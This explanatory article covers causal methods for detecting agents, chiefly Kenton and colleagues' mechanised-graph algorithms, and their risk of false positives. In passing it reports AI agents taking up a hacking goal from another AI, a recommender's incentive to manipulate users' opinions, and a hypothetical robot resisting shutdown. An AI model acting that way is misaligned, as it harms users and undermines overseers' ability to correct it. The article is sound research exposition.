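# Discovering agents from causal models, and the risk of false positives

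## Causal models, agents and the question of mistaken detection

Agent detection uses a description of a system, or experiments on it, to try to establish whether the system contains an agent, meaning something that acts for the sake of an outcome. One family of methods looks for signs of an agent in a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first formal causal definition of an agent and a procedure for finding agents from experimental data.

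Methods for discovering agents from causal models can miss an agent. They can also produce a false positive, which means identifying an agent or a goal in a system that has none by the standard in use. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may produce false positives unless the system meets some fairly strong assumptions.

Much of the demand for detecting agents comes from AI safety. A system that competently pursues a goal may behave badly in conditions its designers did not foresee, and it may seek resources or try to preserve itself because both help with almost any goal. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) notes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Levine also cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face, a goal given to them by another AI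 agent rather than a human. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues hope that a better understanding of agency would let developers check whether a model is dangerously agentic, and design some systems, such as ones that only answer questions, not to be agents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) divides methods for detecting goals into behavioural ones, which examine what a system does, and mechanistic ones, which examine its internal states.

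The same question arises for organisms and institutions. MacDermott and colleagues count bacteria, football teams and governments among goal-directed agents. People routinely say that a country wants something or that a company is pursuing a strategy. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe that such statements, though approximate, can help to predict events, and they ask when a group counts as a single agent. A school of fish avoiding a predator, for example, moves as one without a leader. Their safety worry is that several simple AI systems might inadvertently combine into an agent with goals that none of them has alone.

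### Causal models and interventions

Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, use the example of a lawn with a sprinkler. The model has three variables: whether it rains, whether the sprinkler runs, and whether the grass is green. Arrows show which variables directly influence which. Here one arrow runs from rain to the sprinkler, another from rain to the grass, and a third from the sprinkler to the grass. Each variable also has a rule:

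- It rains on 30% of days.
- The sprinkler runs on every dry day and on no wet day.
- The grass is green if it rains or the sprinkler runs, and otherwise it is brown.

These rules determine how often each combination occurs. The grass is green every day. On 30% of days it rains and the sprinkler is off, and on the other 70% there is no rain and the sprinkler runs.

Suppose someone only watches this lawn. On a day when the sprinkler is off, they can be certain that the grass is green, because an idle sprinkler means rain. Now suppose instead that a visitor shuts off the water every morning, whatever the weather. Closing a tap has no effect on the clouds, so it still rains on 30% of days, and the grass is green on those days only. The sprinkler is off in both cases, but in the first the observer saw that it was off and in the second the visitor made it so. In the notation of the computer scientist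 Judea Pearl, whose framework this literature follows, the two probabilities are

P(green | sprinkler = off) = 1

P(green | do(sprinkler = off)) = 0.3

where "do" marks a value that someone has set from outside. A table of how often each combination occurs cannot yield the second number. To get it, one has to know which rule the visitor has overridden and which rules still hold, and that information is in the arrows. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* has a memorable illustration of the gap: ordinary probability theory cannot express the sentence "Mud does not cause rain". It can only express that mud and rain tend to occur together.

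An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that produces it, from outside the system. A hard intervention fixes the variable at one value, as the visitor does with the tap, and so cuts it off from its usual causes. Under the definition adopted in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a soft intervention replaces the variable's rule with another, which may still depend on the same causes. If an electrician rewires the sprinkler to run only on wet days, it still responds to rain, but in the opposite way, and the grass is again green on just 30% of days. Replanting the lawn with a variety that needs no watering is also a soft intervention, on the rule for the grass.

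Levine explains that in an ordinary causal model, intervening on one variable does not change the mechanisms of the others. For example, replanting the lawn does not change the rule that governs the sprinkler. This assumption is reasonable for clouds and pipes but not for a gardener, who may water differently once the lawn has been replanted.

### Influence diagrams

Suppose the sprinkler belongs to Mr Jones, who sees the weather and then decides whether to turn it on. Rain is a chance variable, which no agent chooses. The sprinkler is a decision variable, which an agent controls. The grass is a utility variable, whose value is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that agent. A causal graph that labels its variables this way is a causal influence diagram. With more than one agent, the graph must also show which agent each decision and utility belongs to, and Kenton and colleagues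 call the result a game graph.

The decision variable differs from the others in having no rule of its own. The modeller leaves the rule open, and the agent fills the gap with a policy, meaning a rule by which it turns what it observes into what it does. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, define the value of a policy π as its expected utility,

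V(π) = E[sum of the utility variables | π],

that is, the average total utility when the agent follows π. The best policy is the one with the highest value. If green grass counts as 1 and brown grass as 0, never watering has a value of 0.3, and so does watering only on wet days. Watering only on dry days has a value of 1, and so does watering every day, because nothing in this utility reflects the cost of water. The diagram therefore predicts that Mr Jones will follow one of the last two policies, though not which.

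Influence diagrams were originally used to help people make decisions. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues used them instead to predict what a machine learning system will do after training on a given objective. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user. Its decision is which posts to show, its utility is the number of clicks, and the user's opinions are a chance variable. Posts affect opinions, and both posts and opinions affect clicks. Because a path of arrows runs from the decision through the opinions to the utility, the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. An analyst can identify this possible incentive from the graph before the system is built. If the arrow from opinions to clicks were missing, the analyst would conclude that there was no such incentive.

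### When the labels are wrong

Those conclusions are only as reliable as the labels, which normally come from the modeller. Kenton and colleagues complain that people often assume the causal model "without much justification". In their 2022 summary for general readers, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, they ask how anyone knows that an influence diagram accurately models a training setup.

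A label makes a claim about what would happen in circumstances that may never have arisen. Imagine two identical lawns. On one, Mr Jones waters on dry days. On the other there is no Mr Jones, only a rain sensor and a fixed circuit that runs the sprinkler when the sensor is dry. The variables, the arrows and all the frequencies are the same. Then someone replants both lawns with a variety that turns brown whenever the sprinkler runs and otherwise stays green. Labelling the sprinkler a decision and the grass a utility implies that, once the news gets through, the sprinkler will stay off. Mr Jones does turn it off. The circuit goes on spraying every dry day, and 70% of the time its lawn is brown. An analyst who had put the same labels on both lawns would have been wrong about the second, and no amount of watching beforehand would have exposed the mistake. (Kenton and colleagues build their definition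 on this difference, asking whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different consequences.)

Leaving an agent out of a causal model can also lead to wrong conclusions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a common design combines an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The action leads to a new state of the world, and the state determines the reward R. The actor does well when the critic's prediction Y for the chosen action is high. The critic does well when its prediction is accurate, so its utility is −(R − Y)². Kenton and colleagues describe a puzzle about this design that the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019. If a diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the machinery, which seems reasonable, then neither the state nor the reward lies on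 the path from the critic's decision to its utility. The standard analysis then implies that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward, although in any practical sense it is trying to influence both.

Kenton and colleagues address the problem by labelling the actor and the critic as separate agents. They also accept a coarser diagram with a single agent that maximises reward, but give no argument for it. Jørgensen and colleagues later gave a formal argument by working out when a causal model with one agent faithfully summarises a more detailed model with several.

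Sometimes the problem is a dependence that the diagram does not show. To remove a recommender's incentive to manipulate users, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's actual clicks. Their diagram of this design contained no incentive to shift opinions, and they judged it safe in that respect. Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, later pointed out that developers usually build such a user model from records of past clicks. If people responded differently to the posts they saw, the records would change, which would change the predicted clicks and then the recommender's policy. Under that reading, the system does influence opinions in a goal-directed way. Kenton and colleagues think the original proposal was probably meant for a different kind of user model, but the diagram alone does not specify which kind is used,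 and the two kinds lead to opposite conclusions about safety.

### The physical and the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the physical and intentional stances closely fits these two sorts of diagram. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett describes the physical stance, from which one predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope, which one can predict from gravity and friction alone. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs. (Dennett also has a design stance, from which one predicts that a thing will work as its designer intended.) Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote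 to their 2019 paper that a causal graph can represent the physical stance and an influence diagram the intentional one. Levine considers the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI, since even the operator of an AI agent that books the wrong flight will ask what it was trying to do. In *True Believers*, Dennett sets out a dispute, for the case of belief, over whether a successful prediction of this sort reveals a fact about the system, as a test reveals a virus, or only a helpful interpretation of it.

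The intentional stance is easy to adopt, and it often works on things that few people would call agents. Part of the reason is that three different processes can look alike from outside:

- Feedback occurs when the results of what a system does return to it as input and alter what it does next.
- Optimisation occurs when a process moves predictably towards a small set of outcomes, a wording close to one that Kenton and colleagues quote from the researcher Alex Flint.
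- Goal pursuit occurs when a system acts as it does because it in some sense expects the action to bring about a particular outcome.

Feedback, confinement to a narrow range, and a goal can each make a quantity settle at some value and return there after a disturbance. They also occur together, as when a driver keeping a car in its lane corrects the steering by feedback, stays within a narrow band of positions, and wants to stay there. Someone who sees only the car's position over time has little evidence of which of the three is at work, or whether all of them are.

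Five small cases, most of them from Kenton and colleagues, are useful for comparing what different methods make of this:

- **The mouse.** A mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares and goes left or right for cheese. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.
- **The rock.** A rock in a pipe is exactly the right size to block the water.
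- **The thermostat.** A thermostat switches on a heater whenever the room is colder than a set temperature.
- **Natural selection.** Over many generations in a cold climate, a species comes to have warmer fur.
- **The trained policy.** Reinforcement learning produces a policy that earns high reward in its training environment, and the developers then freeze it and put it to use.

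## Adaptation to consequences as the mark of an agent

Watching a system may not reveal whether it has a goal, so Kenton and colleagues (2022; published again in *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is a rule, so a thermostat does not adapt its policy when it acts differently on warm and cold days, because it follows the same rule throughout.

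### The argument from reasons

Kenton and colleagues start from an idea of Dennett's, that reasons move agents to act. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent acts for reasons.
2. A reason for an action is a consequence that the agent expects from it and finds desirable.
3. So if the action had different consequences, and the agent knew this, the agent would act differently.

*Discovering Agents* gives the example of a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably change its price.

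The rock in the pipe shows why good results are not enough. With enough rocks and enough pipes, some rock will fit some pipe by accident. If the pipe were wider, the rock would be the same size and water would run past it. Its effect on the water does nothing to explain its size, so blocking the water cannot be the reason for it. (A plumber who chose the rock would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe. Whether the plumber belongs to the system is a question about where to draw its boundary.)

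The claim that agents act for reasons is partly a choice about how to use the word "agent". MacDermott and colleagues point out that some uses of the word include a completely paralysed person, but they set those uses aside because they are interested in goal-directed systems that act. They also say only that agents act *as if* they had preferences, so the claim does not require agents to be conscious.

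In the claim that reasons are expected, desirable consequences, both adjectives are necessary. Two examples from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), a study of the intentions behind actions, show why. In the first, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He expects both results, but only the money is a reason. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. In the second, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and his driving caused the death, but he did not expect it to, so the death was not his reason for driving as he did. His position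 is something like the rock's, because the result was good (by his standards) but came about by accident.

A harder problem is that some reasons for acting do not seem to be consequences. Suppose someone keeps a promise because they made it, and would keep it whatever happened as a result. Changing the results would not change their policy, so a test based on adaptation would find no agent behind that decision. A modeller could avoid this by adding a variable for whether the promise was kept and treating it as an outcome, but would have to know to add it. Kenton and colleagues claim only that humans would *usually* adapt if suitably informed, which is enough for their method to recognise humans as agents in general.

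An agent has to adapt to some changes in the consequences of its actions, but not to all of them. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and that none of these reasons would be enough by itself. If the government abolished the deduction, the other two might still be enough for her to go on giving, even though the deduction had been one of her reasons.

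Even with these repairs, the argument shows only that agents adapt. The definition also needs the converse, that whatever adapts in this way is an agent, and this is where false positives arise. Ward and colleagues met the same difficulty when they built on Kenton and colleagues' idea to infer intentions from behaviour. Under their behavioural definition, a system intends an outcome if, roughly, it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed. They warn that this may attribute intentions to any system that adapts when someone intervenes, which covers "a very broad range of systems". They prove that the behavioural definition agrees with one based on the system's own beliefs and utilities if the system meets two conditions, which few real systems do: it picks the best policy under every intervention, and it prefers one policy to another only when that policy gives it strictly more utility.

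Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it adapts in a particular pattern. To describe the pattern, they need a graph that shows rules as well as events.

### Mechanism variables

The mechanised causal graph comes from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which Kenton and colleagues drew on before its publication. The graph gives each ordinary variable, called an object-level variable, one extra cause. This cause is a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that determines the object-level variable's value. On Mr Jones's lawn, the sprinkler's mechanism is his watering policy, and the grass's mechanism is how that variety of grass responds to water. The graph shows both levels and the arrows among them.

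An arrow between two mechanisms means that one rule depends on another. MacDermott and colleagues draw such an arrow from the mechanism for the grass to Mr Jones's policy, because he would water differently if someone replanted the lawn. The graph for the lawn with the rain sensor is the same except that it lacks this arrow.

Hammond and colleagues start with a game whose players they already know, and they draw arrows into the players' decision rules because rational players choose their rules based on the game. Kenton and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with unlabeled variables. They find out by experiment which mechanisms respond to which, then infer from the arrows which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

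Ryan Carey, who worked on Hammond and colleagues' paper, objected to the definition in a comment on an online summary by Kenton and colleagues. Carey agreed that it works well once someone has neatly divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but pointed out that physical systems do not come already divided. Carey doubted that there is an objectively right answer to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy.

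### The mouse on the ice

The mouse has three object-level variables: its choice of left or right (D), the side where it ends up (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U, which is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not). The choice affects the position and the position affects the cheese, so the arrows run D → X → U. Each variable has a mechanism, which Kenton and colleagues write with a tilde:

- D̃ is the mouse's policy.
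- X̃ is the iciness of the floor, given by the probability p that the mouse ends up on the side it chose.
- Ũ is the distribution of the cheese, given by the probability q that it is on the right.

A mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways. Either it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. The same reasoning applies to going left, so

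P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

P(cheese | left) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, going right yields cheese with probability 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the advantage of going right:

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

This is positive when p and q are both above 0.5 or both below it, and then the mouse should go right. It is negative when one is above 0.5 and the other below, and then the mouse should go left. If either is exactly 0.5, the choice makes no difference.

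| p (goes where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

(A value of p below 0.5 means that the ice usually carries the mouse to the side it did not choose, so it has to aim away from the cheese.)

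Suppose an experimenter holds p at 0.75 and moves most of the cheese to the left, so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A mouse that knows about the change switches from right to left, which establishes an arrow from Ũ to D̃. If the experimenter instead holds q at 0.9 and lowers p from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse again switches from right to left, which establishes an arrow from X̃ to D̃. There are no arrows in the other direction, because the mouse's policy doesn't affect how slippery the ice is or how likely the cheese is to be on the right.

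Whether a change in q crosses 0.5 matters more than its size. When q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the advantage of going right shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10, but right is still the better choice, so the policy stays the same. An experimenter who tried only changes like this would find no arrows and might conclude that the mouse was no more an agent than the rock. The difference is that the rock would stay the same size however much anyone widened the pipe.

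### Terminal edges

Two arrows now lead into the mouse's policy, one from the ice and one from the cheese. The mouse wants the cheese and cares about its position only as a way of getting it. To capture this difference, Kenton and colleagues define a terminal edge. An arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- **W matters for its own sake.** V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has removed W's effects on the variables directly downstream of it.
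- **V responds for the sake of its effects.** V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism once the experimenter has removed V's effects on the variables directly downstream of it.

The experimenter removes an effect by changing the rule for the downstream variable so that the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. Changing the rule, rather than interfering once, gives the agent a chance to learn that the effect is gone.

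The arrow from the cheese to the policy passes the test. Nothing in the model is downstream of the cheese, so there are no effects to remove and the policy still responds to the cheese. To remove the effects of the mouse's choice, the experimenter can wait until the mouse has chosen and then toss a coin to decide which side to put the mouse on. Moving the cheese from right to left now gives the mouse no reason to change its policy, because its choice doesn't affect where it ends up. The response therefore disappears, as it should. Since the arrow is terminal, the choice counts as a decision and the cheese as a utility.

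The arrow from the ice to the policy disappears when the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese. The experimenter can arrange this by handing out cheese with a probability of 0.7 wherever the mouse ends up. The slipperiness of the floor then no longer matters to the mouse, so it stops adapting to changes in p. The mouse values its position only as a means of getting cheese, so the position is labelled a chance variable.

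Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee, and on the way acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off. By their definition, the robot intends all of these steps, because it would skip any step that was going to happen anyway. By contrast, if the coffee is what the robot values, a terminal edge would identify only the coffee. For someone worried about the robot's behaviour, its resistance to being switched off could well be the more important discovery, even though the robot does not value resisting for its own sake.

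The condition on V's effects also excludes some systems that adapt without acting for reasons. Suppose the experimenter sets q with a dial wired to the steering of a clockwork mouse, so that the toy turns right when q is above 0.5 and left when it is below. On the original ice, the toy makes the best choice at every setting, and its policy responds to the cheese just as the real mouse's does. If the experimenter then places both mice by coin toss, the real mouse has no further reason to respond to the dial, but the toy still turns with it. The arrow is therefore not terminal, and the toy does not count as an agent.

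A real mouse might also keep running towards the more likely side out of habit, and it would fail for the same reason as the toy. Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents switch policies only if they gain by it. This assumption fits ideal players better than real mice.

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model included a variable for whether the mouse was still hungry, the cheese might turn out to be only a means to a full stomach. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, objecting that whether something is judged to be an agent at all depends entirely on the choice of variables.

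### What the agent has to know

These experiments work only if the mouse is aware of the change. A mouse that steps for the first time onto ice with p = 0.25 will go right as usual and probably slide away from the cheese. It fails to adapt because it doesn't know about the change, but an experimenter could easily conclude that it can't adapt, like a rock. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition but makes the awareness requirement explicit by saying that an agent would adapt if it *were aware* that its decisions influenced the world differently.

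People are easy to inform because the experimenter can just tell them. For the mouse, Kenton and colleagues suggest repeated trials on the ice, with the mouse able to adjust its policy between trials but not during one. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes the ice or the distribution of the cheese in every trial, waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle, and then estimates its policy from many further trials. An exact measurement would take infinitely many. To intervene on an object-level variable, the experimenter interferes in a single trial after the behaviour has settled, for example by picking the mouse up and moving it, so the mouse has no opportunity to adapt.

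An appendix to their paper shows how learning of this kind produces an arrow between mechanisms. A program repeatedly chooses one of several levers and receives a reward. In the first round, the payout rule determines the reward, which influences the program's policy in the second round, so a path of arrows runs from the payout rule through the first reward to the second policy. If the modeller leaves the first round's choice and reward out of the graph, this path shrinks to a single arrow from the payout rule to the policy. The modeller then merges the two rounds' payout rules into one variable and their policies into another. The result is a terminal arrow from the payout rule to the policy that summarises what the program has learned from experience.

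This partly answers Carey. In a repeated game, a modeller can start from the object-level variables, which take a new value in each round, and treat the rules that persist across rounds as mechanisms. The division between the two is less clear for a person, who may drop a policy halfway through a round after one surprise.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish between interventions made before and after the agents settle on their policies. Agents can adapt to a *pre-policy* intervention. They cannot adapt to a *post-policy* intervention, even if it turns their policy into a bad one. The mouse's original policy of going right earns cheese 70% of the time. If p drops to 0.25 after the mouse has settled on that policy, its success rate falls to 30%. If the mouse learns of the change first, it can go left and still succeed 70% of the time. The change to the ice is the same in both cases, and only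 the timing differs. In a mechanised causal graph, pre-policy interventions are changes to mechanisms and post-policy interventions are changes to object-level variables. An experimenter who makes a change too late and treats it as a change to a mechanism will find no adaptation and may miss an agent. (For a policy that developers have frozen after training, every change comes too late.)

When there are several agents, some may know more than others. Hammond and colleagues assume that everyone knows all the rules of the game, and acknowledge that relaxing this assumption would bring complications they do not address. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends their framework to cases where each agent sees only some of the interventions. For instance, if a tax changes and only one of two competing firms has heard, that firm can revise its prices in response while the other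 carries on as before. Someone testing for agency who assumed that both firms knew about the change could wrongly conclude that only the informed firm was an agent.

### Planning and trial and error

In the mouse's graph, the object-level arrows run from the choice to the position and then to the cheese. The arrows between mechanisms run the other way, from the ice and the cheese to the policy. Kenton and colleagues think this closely matches Scott Garrabrant's view in *Saving Time* (2021), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that "agency is time travel", meaning that an agent is a mechanism through which the future can affect the past. The agent's abstract model of the consequences leads to a choice, and the choice leads to the actual consequences, so no physical effect travels backwards. In the mouse's case, the general fact that cheese is usually on the right holds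 before the choice, and the mouse eats a particular piece of cheese afterwards.

The two views differ on whether an agent must model the future. On Garrabrant's account, an agent models the consequences of its actions and chooses on that basis. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* similarly requires a system to be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes. Kenton and colleagues put the word "expects" in quotation marks, and their test requires only that the policy adapt in the right pattern. A mouse that repeats whatever has worked before can meet that standard after enough trials, without looking ahead.

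MacDermott and colleagues borrow Dennett's classification of agents. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning, and Gregorian agents by learning from others. All four kinds can adapt to new consequences, but at very different speeds. A planner might change course on hearing that the ice is different, whereas a trial-and-error learner would first have to slip many times. MacDermott and colleagues propose to treat agency as a matter of degree by measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes.

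## The algorithms that find decisions and goals in a causal graph

Kenton and colleagues turn the adaptation test into a procedure with two algorithms. Algorithm 1 uses experimental results to draw a mechanised causal graph and mark its terminal edges. Algorithm 2 converts that graph into a game graph. They also add Algorithm 3, which does the reverse, converting a game graph into the mechanised graph that should correspond to it.

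### Drawing the arrows

Algorithm 1 begins with a list of variables and no arrows. It handles mechanisms and object-level variables alike, so the mouse on the ice supplies six variables: the choice D, the position X, the cheese U, and their mechanisms D̃, X̃ and Ũ. For every ordered pair of variables W and V, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Fix every variable except W and V at some value.
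2. Set W to one value and then to another, and compare how V behaves.
3. If V behaves differently, draw an arrow from W to V and move on to the next pair.
4. If it doesn't, try other values for W and for the fixed variables until a difference appears or the combinations run out.

Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out discovery, because the experimenter controls everything except V. With all the other variables fixed, any effect of W on V must be direct.

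Two experiments may be enough to find an arrow that exists. To rule one out, the experimenter has to go through every combination. Take the arrow from the ice to the mouse's policy, X̃ → D̃, and suppose that the experimenter uses only deterministic rules. The choice, the position and the cheese have two values each. There are four deterministic rules for the position: the mouse lands where it aimed, lands on the opposite side, always lands on the left, or always lands on the right. There are also four for the cheese. That makes

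2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128

settings. The same 128 settings cover all five possible arrows into D̃, and testing all 30 possible arrows in the graph takes at most 640. (An experimenter who already knows that the events of a single trial never alter the mouse's policy can leave the three object-level variables alone and test X̃ → D̃ with 16.) Each setting is a small study in itself, since the mouse's behaviour has to settle before anyone can estimate its policy.

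Adding another two-valued variable to the end of the chain, such as whether the mouse is full, multiplies the number of settings by eight. For a chain of n variables, finding the arrows into the first variable's mechanism requires 2^(3n−2) settings, which is 1,024 for four variables and about 268 million for ten. The number rises even more when variables have several causes, since a two-valued variable with three two-valued causes has 256 deterministic rules.

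In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' online summary, a reader asked about the running time. Zachary Kenton replied that he had not considered it in detail, but that it was probably on the order of N² for N variables. That is roughly the number of pairs to test, and it does not count the settings that each pair requires. Faster methods of causal discovery exist, but they usually need stronger assumptions. For example, *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) proves that on the order of n² interventions are enough to recover a causal graph of n variables. The proof needs two extra assumptions, one of which is, roughly, that an intervention affects only variables downstream of it. It also covers only graphs without cycles, but the policies of two players who respond to each other form a cycle.

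Once the arrows are in place, Algorithm 1 determines which arrows between mechanisms are terminal. For an arrow W̃ → Ṽ, it applies the two conditions in turn. It labels the arrow terminal if V's mechanism responds in any setting with W's direct effects cut off. It then removes the label if V's mechanism also responds in any setting with V's direct effects cut off.

The check with V's effects cut off is the procedure's main defence against false positives. It rules out the clockwork mouse wired to a dial, but it cannot rule out a non-agent system whose response depends on its own effects.

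Algorithm 1 also stops with an error if it finds an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism. In an online critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov argues that such arrows are normal for agents that can reflect. A person can switch policy after a single event, and other people who know this will take it into account. The algorithm might return no graph for a system that contains such a person.

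### From arrows to agents and back

Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. For every terminal edge W̃ → Ṽ, it labels V a decision and W a utility. It labels the remaining variables as chance variables. It then assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through a chain. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from the cheese to the policy, so the algorithm finds one agent with one decision and one utility.

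Algorithm 3 does the reverse. It gives every variable in a game graph a mechanism, then works out which mechanisms an agent would need to know about to choose well. To test whether the mechanism of a variable V matters for a decision D, it adds an imaginary cause to V. If knowing that cause would help predict the agent's utility, even for someone who already knew the agent's decision and observations, the algorithm draws an arrow from V's mechanism, Ṽ, to D's mechanism, D̃. In the mouse example, the slipperiness of the ice passes this test, because someone who knows that the mouse went right can better predict whether it gets the cheese by learning how slippery the ice is. The algorithm marks an arrow as terminal if it comes from the mechanism of one of the agent's utilities and a path leads from the decision to that utility without passing through another.

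Kenton and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions described below, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original. Translating a mechanised graph into a game graph and back can lose information, because a game graph cannot show that the rule for a chance variable or a utility depends on another rule. This translation preserves the mechanised graph only if every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal edge.

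### What the guarantee assumes

Under fairly weak conditions, Algorithm 2 finds a given decision. The model must include the agent's utility, or at least something on the way to it, and this must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter which policy is best, and the agent must have an opportunity to respond. Kenton and colleagues add, in a parenthesis, that under these conditions the algorithm "may generate false positives". To exclude them, they make five stronger assumptions:

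1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Paths from decisions to utilities link everything that belongs to one agent, and they never link two agents together.
2. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent follows the best policy available to it, given the policies of the others.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
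4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule, and the agents will know about it.

The correctness theorem states that if a game meets all five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns its true game graph. That graph labels every decision and utility correctly, assigns each one to the right agent, and labels nothing else as a decision or utility.

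Most of the proof shows that the algorithms find every real decision. Assumption 5 lets the experimenter set a utility to 1 if the agent makes one choice and 0 if it makes another, then swap the two values. An agent that always follows the best policy has to switch its choice, so an arrow appears. If the experimenter cuts off the decision's effects, every policy is equally good and the agent has no reason to switch, so the arrow keeps its terminal label.

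The proof that nothing else is a decision takes only a few lines. Suppose that V is not a decision, but an arrow into its mechanism has a terminal label. Kenton and colleagues write that the later check will remove the label "by Assumption 4". But Assumption 4 just states that such arrows lead only into the mechanisms of decisions, which gives no reason why the check should succeed. The theorem therefore rules out false positives of this kind only in systems assumed to contain nothing that could cause them. It doesn't help with a system that might contain a non-agent whose rule adapts in the same pattern, and biological regulation and natural selection are obvious candidates for such a non-agent.

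How much this matters depends on what makes something a decision. Kenton and colleagues also present their method as a new definition of an agent. If a decision is defined as a variable whose mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, Assumption 4 is true by definition. False positives are then impossible, but there is also nothing to check the results against. If some other standard determines what counts as a decision, Assumption 4 is a factual claim that someone has to check for each system. Kenton and colleagues' warning about false positives makes sense only on this second reading.

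"Discovering Agents" does little to test the assumption. It describes the assumptions other than Assumption 1 as comparatively benign, and its examples deliberately break only Assumption 1. Its one worked example of a system with no agents is a chain of three variables, X → Y → Z, with no arrows between the mechanisms. Algorithm 2 correctly finds no agents in it, but so would any method that looks for mechanisms that respond to each other.

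### Are mechanisms independent?

The case for Assumption 4 rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which is popular in causal modelling. Kenton and colleagues call the assumption a weak form of this principle. As *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) formulates it, a system's variables come from autonomous modules that neither influence nor carry information about one another. The usual example is the dependence of air temperature on altitude. Some countries are more mountainous than others, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in all of them, and moving a town uphill does not change it. One way to make "carry information" precise is to write each mechanism as a string of bits. The mechanisms are independent if compressing the strings together saves no space compared with compressing them separately.

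The principle has a good record. Kenton and colleagues mention that it helped researchers discover the first exoplanet with water in its atmosphere. Assumption 4 is also much weaker than full independence, because it allows a chance variable's mechanism to respond to other mechanisms as long as the response does not fit the terminal pattern.

Jørgensen and colleagues supply a further argument, which starts from a detailed model and a coarser one that faithfully summarises it. If the detailed mechanisms underlying some variable respond to nothing else, they prove, that variable cannot be a non-trivial agent in the summary, provided that the summary does not blur together different values of the variable's causes. An analyst who could establish independence among the parts would thus have a reason to rule out an agent in the whole. (The result has to say "non-trivial" because anything at all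 can count as maximising a utility that stays the same whatever happens.)

Kenton and colleagues' results imply that the independence principle fails wherever there are agents, because an agent adapts its policy to the mechanisms that matter to it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the principle probably fails for data about societies and for data that reinforcement learning agents generate during training. This makes it awkward to use for finding agents, since an analyst must already know whether an agent is present to tell whether the principle applies. They would rather use Algorithm 1 first to find the dependent mechanisms, then apply the principle to systems that have none.

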